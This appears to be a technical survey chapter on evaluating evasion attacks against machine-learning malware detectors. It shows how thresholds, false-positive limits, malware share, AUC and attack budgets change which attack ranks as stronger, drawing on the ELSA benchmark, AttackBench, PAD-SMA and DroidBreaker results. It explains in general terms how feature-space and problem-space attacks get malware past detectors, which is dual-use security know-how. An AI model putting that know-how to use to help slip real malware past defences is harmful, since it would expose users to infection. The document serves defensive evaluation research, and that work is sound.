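
Suppose that a detector gives every file a score between 0 and 1, and that all malware scores 0.95 before an attack. Attack X lowers all of these scores to 0.60. Attack Y lowers 40% of them almost to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Of the benign files, 95% score between 0.1 and 0.5, 4% score 0.70 and 1% score 0.92.

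| | No attack | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at threshold 0.5 (FPR 5%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Recall at threshold 0.9 (FPR 1%) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |

At a detection threshold of 0.5, X gets no malware past the detector and Y gets 40% through. At 0.9, X gets all of it through and Y still gets 40%. The ranking reverses at 0.60 because X lowers the score of every malicious file to that value. Each ranking is correct for someone who runs the detector at the corresponding threshold.

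An attack that stops as soon as a file evades detection tends to leave the file's score just below the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would catch many of these files. But an attacker facing the lower threshold would have kept altering the files. A fair comparison at several thresholds therefore requires rerunning such attacks at each one, not just rescoring the same altered files.

### Choosing the threshold by its false alarms

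A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning, because the share of benign files that score above it differs between detectors. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) combined neural networks in several ways to detect Android malware and used a threshold of 0.5 for every combination. The combinations flagged between 0.38% and 1.66% of benign apps, a more than fourfold difference.

A company would more likely choose its threshold based on how many false alarms it can handle. If it scans a million benign files a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. Biggio (2024) notes in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* that when malicious events are very rare, even extremely low false positive rates are typically unacceptable. The company needs to know how much malware an attack gets past the detector at a threshold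 it could use. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate measures this.

Accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 can reverse the ranking. On a test set that is half malware, accuracy would be 0.975 under X and 0.775 under Y, so Y looks far more dangerous. But X would leave a company that can tolerate only 1% false positives with no protection.

To fix the false positive rate, a researcher scores unaltered benign files, picks the threshold that flags the chosen share of them, and keeps that threshold during the attack. These files should not come from the test set. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that calibrating thresholds on test data easily produces over-optimistic results. If the attack also alters benign files, the threshold should still stay the same, because raising it to restore the old false positive rate would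 make the detector miss more malware.

Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of benign files. With 1,000 of them, a limit of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so one or two unusual programs determine the threshold.

### The area under the ROC curve

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half.

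Before the attack, the AUC in the example is 1.0, because all malware scores higher than all benign files. Under X it is 0.95, because malware with a score of 0.60 still scores higher than 95% of benign files. Under Y it is 0.60, because 60% of malware scores higher than every benign file and the rest scores higher than none. By AUC, Y is a much stronger attack than X, although the detector misses all malware under X at a false positive rate of 1%.

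AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, each with equal weight. Rates up to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so even a recall of 0 there lowers AUC by at most 0.01. Arp and colleagues recommend considering the curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate. In the example, average recall over rates up to 1% is 0 under X and 0.6 under Y, so X is the stronger attack by this measure.

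Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of the same study, give a real example from software that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. They compared VulDeePecker, a neural network, with a support vector machine, which is a simpler kind of classifier, and a set of standard models from the AutoSklearn library:

| Model | AUC | Recall at an FPR of 2.9% |
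|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Support vector machine | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.982 | 0.894 |

VulDeePecker missed about five times as many vulnerabilities as the support vector machine, although their AUCs differ by only 0.002. It also had a slightly higher AUC than the AutoSklearn models but a lower recall. Although this example compares detectors, attacks change the ROC curve too, so AUC and recall can rank two attacks in opposite orders.

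### How the malware share changes the ranking

Accuracy also depends on the malware share π. A detector is right about a share R of malicious files and a share 1 − FPR of benign ones, so its accuracy is πR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR). Subtracting the accuracy after an attack from the accuracy before it gives:

accuracy drop = π × rise in miss rate + (1 − π) × rise in FPR

The second term is zero for attacks that alter only malware, which leaves the earlier formula. When an attack affects both malware and benign files, π sets the weight of each kind of error.

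Attack A from the previous section raised the miss rate by 0.40 and did not change the false positive rate, while attack B raised the miss rate by 0.25 and the false positive rate by 0.45. The table gives each attack's accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Malware share | Drop under A | Drop under B | Stronger by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 44.8 | B |
| 10% | 4 | 43 | B |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | B |
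| 75% | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 90% | 36 | 27 | A |

A and B tie when 0.40π = 0.25π + 0.45(1 − π), which gives π = 0.75. Published test sets fall on both sides of this value. Silva and colleagues' test set was 4% malware, while the one Salman and colleagues used to compare three attacks was about 86% malware. A and B would rank differently by accuracy on those two sets even if each attack's error rates were the same on both.

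Choosing the mix of files affects an accuracy ranking in the same way as choosing how much weight a miss gets relative to a false alarm. Dividing the formula by 1 − π leaves the rise in the miss rate multiplied by π/(1 − π), plus the rise in the false positive rate. At π = 0.75 the multiplier is 3, the number of false alarms per miss at which A and B swapped places in the previous section. A researcher who tests on whatever files are available therefore sets this weight, probably without meaning to.

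The share of malware can change which attack does more damage, even when the cost of each error is known. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, A did more damage than B to a company that loses $500 per miss and $10 per false alarm. If the company instead scans a million files, of which 1% are malicious, A adds 4,000 misses, which cost $2 million. B adds 2,500 misses and 445,500 false alarms, which together cost about $5.7 million. This again assumes that the attacker can alter every benign file.

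Recall, the false positive rate and attack success rate don't depend on the share of malware, π, because each is computed from only one class of file. AUC doesn't depend on π either. F1 does, and the F1 ranking of the two attacks reverses at a malware share of about 62%.

### Precision when malware is rare

Precision depends heavily on π, but changing π never changes which of two attacks lowers it more. The formula in terms of rates is:

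precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose that the false positive rate is 1% and an attack on malware lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.50.

| Malware share | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In a set of 100,000 files, 1% of them malicious, the detector flags 950 malicious and 990 benign files before the attack. After the attack, it flags 500 malicious files and the same 990 benign files, so about two in three alerts are false. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the same attack barely affects precision, because there are far fewer benign files to flag for each malicious one.

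The ranking stays the same because the number of true positives per false positive is R/FPR × π/(1 − π), and the second factor is the same for every attack on a given test set. The attack with the lower R/FPR therefore always has the lower precision. R/FPR is 0.55/0.05 = 11 for A and 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 for B, so B lowers precision more at any malware share. If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, a reader can also use the formula to convert precision on a balanced test set to precision at a more realistic malware share.

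### How often researchers get this wrong

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that apply machine learning to security, from four leading conferences over ten years, and looked for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Two of the mistakes concern the choice and interpretation of measures:

- **Inappropriate performance measures** don't account for the conditions in which the system will run, such as rare malware or the need for few false alarms. The reviewers found this mistake in 33% of the papers.
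- **The base rate fallacy** means interpreting a result without considering how rare the malicious cases are. They found it in 10%.

These percentages correspond to ten and three papers. More than half of the papers used inappropriate measures if we include those where the mistake was only partly present. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true figures may be higher. But only six of the 30 papers were about malware detection, and the reviewers did not examine how researchers rank evasion attacks, so the review can't show how often a bad measure has produced a wrong ranking.

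Arp and colleagues also surveyed researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 49 of 135 replied. Of these, 77% thought that the base rate fallacy was frequent in security papers, although the review found it in only 10%. Only 46% thought it was easy to avoid. This seems pessimistic, since the correction is the one-line formula above, but using the formula requires the real share of malware, which a researcher may not know.

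Arp and colleagues trained and tested a detector on 10,000 benign Android apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play and repeated the experiment. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. The formula for the accuracy drop applies here too, although this was not an attack. With one malicious app for every ten benign ones, the fall in recall accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.4-point drop in accuracy. The fall in precision from 0.968 to 0.930 implies that the false positive rate rose by about 0.3 points, which accounts for almost all the rest.

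They recommend precision and recall when malicious cases are rare, but prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) when a test set contains too much malware. The MCC measures how closely the verdicts match the labels, from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for guessing, but it also depends on the malware share. With a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 1%, the MCC is 0.94 if half of the files are malicious and 0.68 if 1% are. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the MCC or precision for their own mix of files.

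### The ELSA benchmark

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, runs a benchmark for Android malware detectors that fixes several of these settings. According to ELLIS's event notice, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, the project held a competition on the benchmark at the IEEE SaTML conference in April 2025. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes three tracks that researchers could enter independently.

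ELSA provides 75,000 apps from 2017–2019 for training. The two tracks that involve attacks use 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020–2022 for testing. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give the scoring rules:

| Track | Test | Winner | False positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature-space attack, changing up to 25, 50 or 100 features | Highest recall at 100 features | 1% |
| 2 | Problem-space attack on the app files | Highest recall under attack | 1% |
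| 3 | Newer apps in four successive test sets, no attack | Largest area under F1 over time | None |

Ties in track 1 go to the detector with the higher recall at 50 features, then at 25, then without an attack, and finally to the one with the lower false positive rate. In track 2, recall without an attack breaks ties, followed by the false positive rate. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the budget in track 2 as 100 features, but ELSA's instructions limit the size of the data the attack adds to an app.

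Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues won track 1 with DeepTrust, which passes an app through a sequence of neural networks. If a network meets a condition, such as a high enough malware score, its score decides the verdict. Otherwise, the app goes to the next network. The table compares DeepTrust with four other detectors and with SAdvNet, one of DeepTrust's networks used alone. Drebin is a linear detector that shares its name with the dataset described earlier, and SecSVM is a version of Drebin that weights features more evenly. SVM-CB limits the influence of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network updated on new data with a method meant to preserve its earlier correct verdicts.

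| Detector | FPR | Recall, no attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 0.783 | 0.433 | 0.338 | 0.199 |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 0.754 | 0.150 | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 0.754 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 0.596 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SAdvNet (over the limit) | 1.70% | 0.802 | 0.470 | 0.266 | 0.124 |

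Without the false positive limit, SAdvNet would have had the highest recall both before the attack and at 25 features. It flags more malware partly because it flags more apps overall, including benign ones, and the limit stops a detector from ranking first this way. The benchmark tests benign and malicious apps separately, so the share of malware can't affect the results of the two attack tracks.

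However, the limit only caps the false positive rates and doesn't make them equal. DeepTrust flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps, one below the maximum, while SecSVM flagged 22 and Drebin 18. SecSVM could have used a lower threshold and perhaps caught more malware. DeepTrust's lead at 100 features, 249 malicious apps against 68, is so large that unequal false positive rates probably don't explain all of it, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure. Entrants submit a score for each app, so anyone with the submissions could compare recall on unaltered malware at exactly the same false positive rate. For altered malware, they would have to run the attack again, because it stops once an app evades detection.

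The number of benign apps also limits how precise the rule can be. DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms on 5,000 apps, so its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%. Entrants also knew that these apps were all benign, so they could have tuned their thresholds on the same files that decided whether they qualified.

A 1% limit on the false positive rate is still generous where malware is rare. If 1% of apps were malicious, fewer than half of DeepTrust's alerts would be correct even without an attack (a precision of 0.45), compared with about two-thirds of Drebin's (0.68). Under the attack that changes 100 features, DeepTrust's precision would be about 0.17. Like Joyce and colleagues, ELSA left out files with uncertain labels, here apps that one to nine antivirus products flagged, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

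The ranking of detectors also changed with the type of attack. In track 2, C-PCT had the highest recall of the official entrants, at 0.358, while SecSVM, which had done better in track 1, had only 0.117. DeepTrust was not an official entrant, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that its recall was 0.777, almost the same as without an attack. That is 117% higher than C-PCT's recall. Their introduction gives the margin as 217%, which is actually the ratio of the two recalls. DeepTrust lost three-quarters of its recall to the strongest attack in track 1, so its result in track 2 may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

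Drebin caught no malware under the strongest attack in track 1 but had the best score in track 3, at 0.793 against DeepTrust's 0.782. In track 3, nine in ten test apps are benign and there is no limit on false positives, so F1 determines how misses are weighed against false alarms. A different mix of benign and malicious apps could therefore change the ranking.

The competition ranks detectors and runs only one attack in each of the first two tracks, so it doesn't show which attack is strongest. Researchers could use similar rules to rank attacks by running several on one detector with the same threshold, files and budget. The ranking would hold for that threshold and budget.

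## How the attack budget changes the ranking

After fixing the detector, threshold and test files, a researcher still has to decide how much the attacker may change. One attack can be stronger than another when both may change 10 features of a file, but weaker when both may change 50. If both attacks alter only malware, their ranking will reverse on accuracy, recall, precision and F1 together.

### Success as a curve

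The difficulty of a file is the smallest budget at which a given attack gets it past a given detector. If changing 10 features is enough and changing 9 is not, the difficulty is 10. If the attack never succeeds, the difficulty is infinite. The success rate at a budget *b* is then:

- S(b) = files with a difficulty of at most *b* / all attacked files

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, defines success at a given budget in this way. The curve of success against budget is the cumulative distribution of difficulty, so it never falls as the budget grows.

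Suppose two attacks, P and Q, target the 950 malicious files that the example detector catches. The table gives the number of files at each level of difficulty and the cumulative success rates.

| Features changed | Files with this difficulty, P | Files with this difficulty, Q | Success at this budget, P | Success at this budget, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 190 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 190 | 95 | 40% | 10% |
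| 25 | 95 | 380 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 95 | 285 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 190 | 60% | 100% |
| Never evades | 380 | 0 | – | – |

The curves for P and Q cross at 25 features. The accuracy drop is the malware share times clean recall times S(b), so at 10 features P lowers accuracy by 19 points and Q by less than 5. At 50 features P lowers it by 28.5 points and Q by 38. A paper that tested only one of these budgets would report a clear winner and miss that the ranking reverses at the other.

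A single typical difficulty is a poor substitute for the curve. The median is 25 features for both attacks, which hides the fact that their curves cross. The average over successful files is more misleading, at 17.5 features for P and 46 for Q. P appears to need far fewer features because the average leaves out the 380 files that P never gets past the detector.

### When every attack succeeds

If the budget is large enough, several attacks may all reach a 100% success rate, which then can't be used to rank them. For example, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked Drebin, a linear Android malware detector, by adding objects to apps. Accuracy under attack, evidently measured on malware alone, was 0.58 with up to 5 added objects and 0.00 with up to 25. With a budget of 25 objects, an attack that needed only 6 would tie with one that needed 24.

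Scano and colleagues compared attacks that had full knowledge of the detector. Their own attack, DroidBreaker, got all 100 test apps past Drebin, and so did the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues after Scano's team repaired its code. But DroidBreaker changed an average of 1.0 feature per app, while the other attack changed 20.7.

A curve can also level off far below 100%. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, the success rate rose only from 2.61% to 3.51% when the limit on the size of the change was raised 40-fold, from 0.005 to 0.20.

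The number of steps also limited the attack in these experiments. With a limit of 0.20 but only 10 steps of 0.005 each, the attack could move a feature by at most 0.05. Its success rate was 2.84%, almost the same as the 2.85% it had reached with a limit of 0.05. With 50 steps it reached 3.51%, and running it for up to 200 steps made no further difference. So a shortage of steps doesn't explain the low success rate at the largest limit. Either the detector is hard to evade or the attack is poor at finding a way past it, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

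### When a small drop means a weak attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes a detector, PAD-SMA, that looked robust until it faced a stronger attack. PAD-SMA combines an Android malware detector with a second model that checks for signs of tampering, and its developers trained both on altered files. The paper reports that 15 earlier attacks had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes.

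Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's σ-binary is a feature-space attack for detectors whose features are all yes-or-no, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. It tries to change as few features as possible. Many older attacks come from image recognition and produce fractional changes, which a researcher must then round to 0 or 1, and this can undo the attack.

Each app was described by 10,000 features, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and each gradient-based attack ran for 10,000 steps. The table gives success rates for attacks that could change any number of features. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are networks trained on altered files, without a second model. The three versions of PGD differ in how they scale each step.

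| Attack | Undefended network | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW (makes the overall change small) | 100% | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| σ-zero (changes few features) | 100% | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| Mimicry (imitates benign apps) | 99.81% | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| PGD, ℓ1 version | 100% | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| PGD, ℓ2 version | 100% | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
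| PGD, ℓ∞ version | 100% | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

With no limit on the attack budget, six of the seven attacks tie at 100% on the undefended network, so its results are useless for ranking them. Against PAD-SMA, they range from 36.82% to 94.56%.

On a test set that is half malware, an attack success rate of 16.55% would lower PAD-SMA's accuracy by about 8 points, and a rate of 94.56% would lower it by about 47. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the detector was fairly safe. A small accuracy drop shows that a particular attack failed, but a better one may still succeed.

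Most of the increase doesn't depend on the new attack, since the ℓ2 version of PGD already reached 79.90% in these tests. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi fault earlier evaluations for running attacks for too few steps, using the same settings against every defence and rounding crudely. Rounding alone raised CW's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.25% with the better of two common methods to 36.82% with theirs. Differences in the apps or in how the detector was trained could also explain some of the gap from the earlier tests.

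The attacker's knowledge matters even more. When σ-binary ignored PAD-SMA's second model, its success rate fell from 94.56% to 3.32%. Its few successes changed a median of only 2 features, compared with 4 against a weaker defence that it evaded 91.75% of the time. Judging by the median alone would make PAD-SMA look easier to evade, which is the same error as averaging over P's successes.

Limiting the number of changed features also changes which defence looks best against σ-binary:

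| Detector | Up to 10 features | Up to 50 features | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA holds up better at 10 and 50 features, and PAD-SMA does slightly better with no limit. The gap at 50 features is about 25 points and the gap with no limit is 2, so a single ranking based on the last column would give a poor idea of how the two compare. (The paper's sample size is unclear. It reports attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, but a random fifth of its dataset should contain only about 2,300.)

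Attacks can also look weak because of software bugs. Pintor and colleagues found that the implementations of PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last altered input they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. The researchers found the same bug when they repeated a published attack on MalConv. The detector still caught 26 of 100 altered files, but for 12 of those, the attack had found a version that evaded detection and then discarded it. Returning those versions would apparently have cut accuracy under attack from 0.26 to about 0.14.

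Pintor and colleagues recommend running an attack with no limit to check that it works. An image attack with no limit should always succeed, because it could turn the image into a completely different one. The check is less conclusive for malware, because an attacker who may only add features, or who must keep the program working, may have no way to get some files past the detector.

### FGSM and PGD on EMBER2018

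FGSM ranked above PGD in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, but the two attacks did not use their shared limit equally.

The study described each file in EMBER2018, a dataset of Windows programs, by 30 numbers, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The budget ε is the most that an attack may shift any of these numbers. FGSM shifts every number by the full ε. PGD takes ten steps of ε/4, which is more than enough to reach the limit, but steps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The study therefore also reports the straight-line distance PGD moves a file, divided by the distance FGSM moves it. This ratio falls from 0.842 at the smallest budget to 0.770 at the largest.

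These ratios let us compare the attacks at the same overall size of change. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's changes are 0.782 times as large as FGSM's, or about the size FGSM makes at a budget of 0.0782. The fourth column below gives FGSM's estimated success at that smaller budget, using linear interpolation between the published results, starting from the 11.8% of files that the detector misclassified before any attack.

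| Budget ε | FGSM | PGD | FGSM with changes as large as PGD's | FGSM's lead at equal budget | FGSM's lead at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% | 25.4% | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 30.3% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% | 34.6% | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 39.7% | 9.2 | 3.5 |
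| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 47.8% | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 52.9% | 7.5 | 7.7 |

FGSM still leads in every row, but its average lead falls from about 6 points to about 3, so about half of its advantage came from making larger changes. The smallest lead, 1.0 point, amounts to about 12 of the 1,195 test files and could easily be chance.

The fairer comparison depends on what limits the attacker. If the limit is on how much each feature can change, the attacks had the same budget and PGD used it poorly. If the limit is on the total change across features, it is better to compare the attacks at equal total change. But neither measure corresponds closely to the effort of altering a real program, and the study did not turn its altered feature values back into working files.

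FGSM's success rate also falls slightly between the last two budgets, which a cumulative distribution can't do. It falls because FGSM always moves by the full budget and can overshoot, so a file may evade the random forest at 0.15 but not at 0.20. To get a true difficulty curve, a researcher would count a file as evading at 0.20 if it evaded at that or any smaller budget.

#### Errors from before the attack

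The success rate in this study includes errors the detector made before any attack, whereas *More Is Never Less* (2026) measures success only on malware that the detector caught beforehand. These original errors add 11.8 points to both attacks' rates, which makes FGSM and PGD look more alike. At the smallest budget, FGSM's rate is 18% higher than PGD's with the errors included and 69% higher without them (7.1 points versus 4.2).

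#### Why FGSM might do better

The paper attributes this to PGD fitting its changes too closely to the substitute network. If so, PGD's success rate should drop more than FGSM's from the substitute to the forest. The paper reports a "transferability score" for each attack, defined as success on the forest divided by success on the substitute. Dividing the forest results by these scores should therefore give the success rates on the substitute.

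The paper reports transfer scores of about 66% for both attacks at all eight budgets. This can't be right if success on the substitute rose with the budget, as the paper also reports. The scores seem to be the forest results divided by a constant, so they don't measure how well the attacks carried over. They are therefore not evidence for the explanation, though it may still be correct.

#### The Resilience Index

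A higher score on the study's Resilience Index should mean that the detector withstood the attack better. With A for clean accuracy and A′ for accuracy under attack, the formula is:

- index = 100 × [0.4 × A′/A + 0.4 × (1 − success rate) + 0.2 × (DER + 100)/200]

DER is the change in how often a separate anomaly detector flags the files. At a budget of 0.15, A′ was 0.471 under FGSM and 0.563 under PGD, but the reported DER was −33.31 for both.

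| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × A′/A | 0.214 | 0.255 |
| 0.4 × (1 − success rate) | 0.188 | 0.225 |
| 0.2 × (DER + 100)/200 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Index from the formula | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| Index printed in the paper | 54.99 | 49.76 |

Under the formula, the detector is more resilient to PGD than to FGSM, as expected, since PGD was less successful. The printed values show the reverse. The paper then treats FGSM's higher printed score as a point in the attack's favour, although the index measures the detector's resilience. Swapping the two printed values would correct the order, but they would still not match the formula exactly.

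The DER value of −33.31 is also a problem because it is a relative change. The anomaly detector flagged 34.06% of files before the attack and 22.72% afterwards, a fall of 11.34 percentage points. Using −11.34 instead would raise both indices by about 2 and leave their order unchanged.

There was little need for an index here. Accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and AUC all put FGSM ahead at this budget.

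#### What the significance test tests

The study reports that FGSM's lead is statistically significant (p < 0.002), based on *t*-tests that treat the eight budgets as eight repetitions. But every budget used the same files, forest, substitute network and random seed. A file that FGSM gets past the forest at a budget of 0.05 will usually get past it at 0.075 too. The tests therefore show that the lead is consistent across budgets, but they give little evidence about whether it would appear in a new experiment.

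The printed statistics don't match the published success rates either. A paired test on the eight differences gives a *t* of about 6.6, but the paper reports 5.234. An ordinary two-sample test gives about 1.0, but the paper reports 4.917.

At a budget of 0.10, FGSM caused about 110 more errors than PGD on 1,195 files, which is too many to attribute to chance in the choice of test files. A more serious limitation is that both attacks used only one substitute network. Training several from different random starts, and repeating both attacks on each, would show whether FGSM's lead depends on that particular network.

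### One score for the whole curve

Cinà and colleagues wanted to rank attacks without choosing a single budget. AttackBench records the smallest change each attack needs to fool a model on each image. It then builds an imaginary best attack from the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. An attack's optimality measures how close its curve is to the best attack's curve.

The calculation uses the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. This area has a simple meaning if one counts only files that the model classified correctly before the attack. Accuracy on those files is 1 − S(b), and the area under it up to a budget ε₀ is the average difficulty, with anything harder than ε₀ counted as ε₀. Here ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack has fooled the model on every file. If D is the average for the attack in question and D* is the average for the best attack,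 the formula becomes:

- optimality = (ε₀ − D) / (ε₀ − D*)

An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. AttackBench averages an attack's scores over several models to get its global optimality.

Suppose that the hardest file needs 100 features under either attack P or attack Q, and that using the easier attack for each file gives an average of 36.5. P averages 50.5, because each of its 380 failures counts as 100, and Q averages 46. P scores 49.5/63.5 = 0.78 and Q scores 54/63.5 = 0.85, so Q is slightly ahead.

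A weakness of the score's formula is that adding a new attack can reverse the order of two existing ones, even though neither has changed. If a third attack gets every file through with 25 changes, the range stops at 25 features, and the averages become 18 for P and 23.5 for Q. P is then 7 features below the limit and Q only 1.5, which puts P well ahead of Q instead of behind it. Such a reversal is less likely in a large pool of attacks, such as the 102 implementations in AttackBench, but a new and much better attack could still cause one.

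#### An equal limit on queries

AttackBench also gives every attack the same computation budget of 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to get a score or backwards to get a gradient. Counting steps instead would be unfair because some attacks make several queries per step. The software counts the queries itself, stops an attack that reaches the limit and keeps the best result found so far.

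Versions of the same attack performed very differently. In a test on small images, APGD, a refinement of PGD, had a global optimality of 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in another library's version. That library restarted the attack five times by default, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller changes. Beating the second version would have been easy and would have shown little about a new attack's strength.

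#### What would have to change for malware

Cinà and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they write that the method is general enough to adapt to malware detection. It would need several changes:

- The test should attack only malware, at a fixed detection threshold, and leave benign files as they are.
- Changed features, added bytes or some other practical cost would have to replace the distance between images.
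- An altered program should count as a success only if it still works. Otherwise an attack could earn a low difficulty by breaking files cheaply.
- The range of budgets would need a fixed upper limit, because some files may never evade any attack, in which case ε₀ would not exist.
- The benchmark would have to include attacks that don't use gradients, since most attacks on real files are of this kind. Cinà and colleagues plan this extension.

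Results on images don't necessarily carry over to malware. On AttackBench, σ-zero ranked first among attacks designed to change as few pixels as possible, with a global optimality of at least 98.4%. Against the PAD-SMA malware detector, its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than σ-binary's and no higher than that of the ℓ2 version of PGD.

### Budgets in different units

Malware researchers limit attacks in units that can't be converted into one another. *Tarallo* counts how many calls to system functions the attack must insert before a file evades detection, a direct measure of difficulty. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* limits the MalGuise attack to 240 search steps, in six rounds of 40, and lets the file grow by up to 5%. If a file fails to evade detection, a reader can't tell which limit stopped it, and doubling one of them might not help.

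Even for a single attack, the number of changed features depends on how they are counted. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues copies parts of benign apps into malicious ones, which adds side-effect features. In Scano and colleagues' tests on Drebin, the attack reported an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps differed from the originals in an average of 20.7. Under a 10-feature limit, the average app would be within the limit by the first count but over it by the second.

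The gap between two attacks also depends on the unit of measurement. On SecSVM, the version of Drebin with more even weights, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack changed about four times as many features as DroidBreaker (26.6 against 6.2). But it changed more than 100 times as many parts of the app itself, such as permissions and function calls (an average of 913.5 against 8.6). It increased app size by 23.87%, compared with 0.17% for DroidBreaker.

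Which attack is better can depend on whether the attacker needs to limit queries or time. In AttackBench's tests on small images, APGD and an attack called DDN had the same global optimality of 92.9% when the budget was measured as straight-line distance. APGD used fewer queries than DDN (1,530 versus 1,996) but took longer (709 seconds versus 278).

The time a query takes also depends on the target. A query to a model on the attacker's own computer may take a fraction of a second. When Scano and colleagues sent altered apps to VirusTotal, the analysis took about a minute per app. At that speed, 10,000 queries would take about a week, and a service might well notice them.

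Scano and colleagues also compared DroidBreaker with an earlier attack, AdvDroidZero, when the attacker could only query the detector. They used 100 malicious apps from each of two datasets, all of which the detectors had caught. The table gives the average success rate over four detectors for the apps from 2018 and over three detectors for those from 2020–2022. These rates include apps that the attacks broke. Excluding those apps would lower AdvDroidZero's rates more than DroidBreaker's.

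| Queries allowed | DroidBreaker, older apps | AdvDroidZero, older apps | DroidBreaker, newer apps | AdvDroidZero, newer apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.0% | 68.5% | 85.3% | 11.3% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 21.0% |
| 30 | 96.3% | 83.0% | 91.0% | 28.3% |
| 40 | 96.3% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 31.3% |

DroidBreaker leads at every budget, but on the older apps its lead shrinks from 27.5 points at 10 queries to about 12 at 40. It had almost no room to improve after the first 10 queries, while AdvDroidZero kept improving. Reporting only the 40-query result would greatly understate DroidBreaker's advantage for an attacker who can make only a few queries.

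With an equal number of queries, the two attacks changed the apps by very different amounts. AdvDroidZero altered an average of 3,817 parts of each older app and 9,317 of each newer one, while DroidBreaker altered 337 and 328. AdvDroidZero also increased app size by about 12%, compared with 0.65% for DroidBreaker. DroidBreaker ranks higher whichever of these units is used to measure the budget, because it succeeded more often while using no more queries, changing fewer parts and adding less to the file. If AdvDroidZero had needed more queries but fewer changes, the ranking would have depended on which of the two matters more to the attacker.

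## How the difficulty of the files changes the ranking

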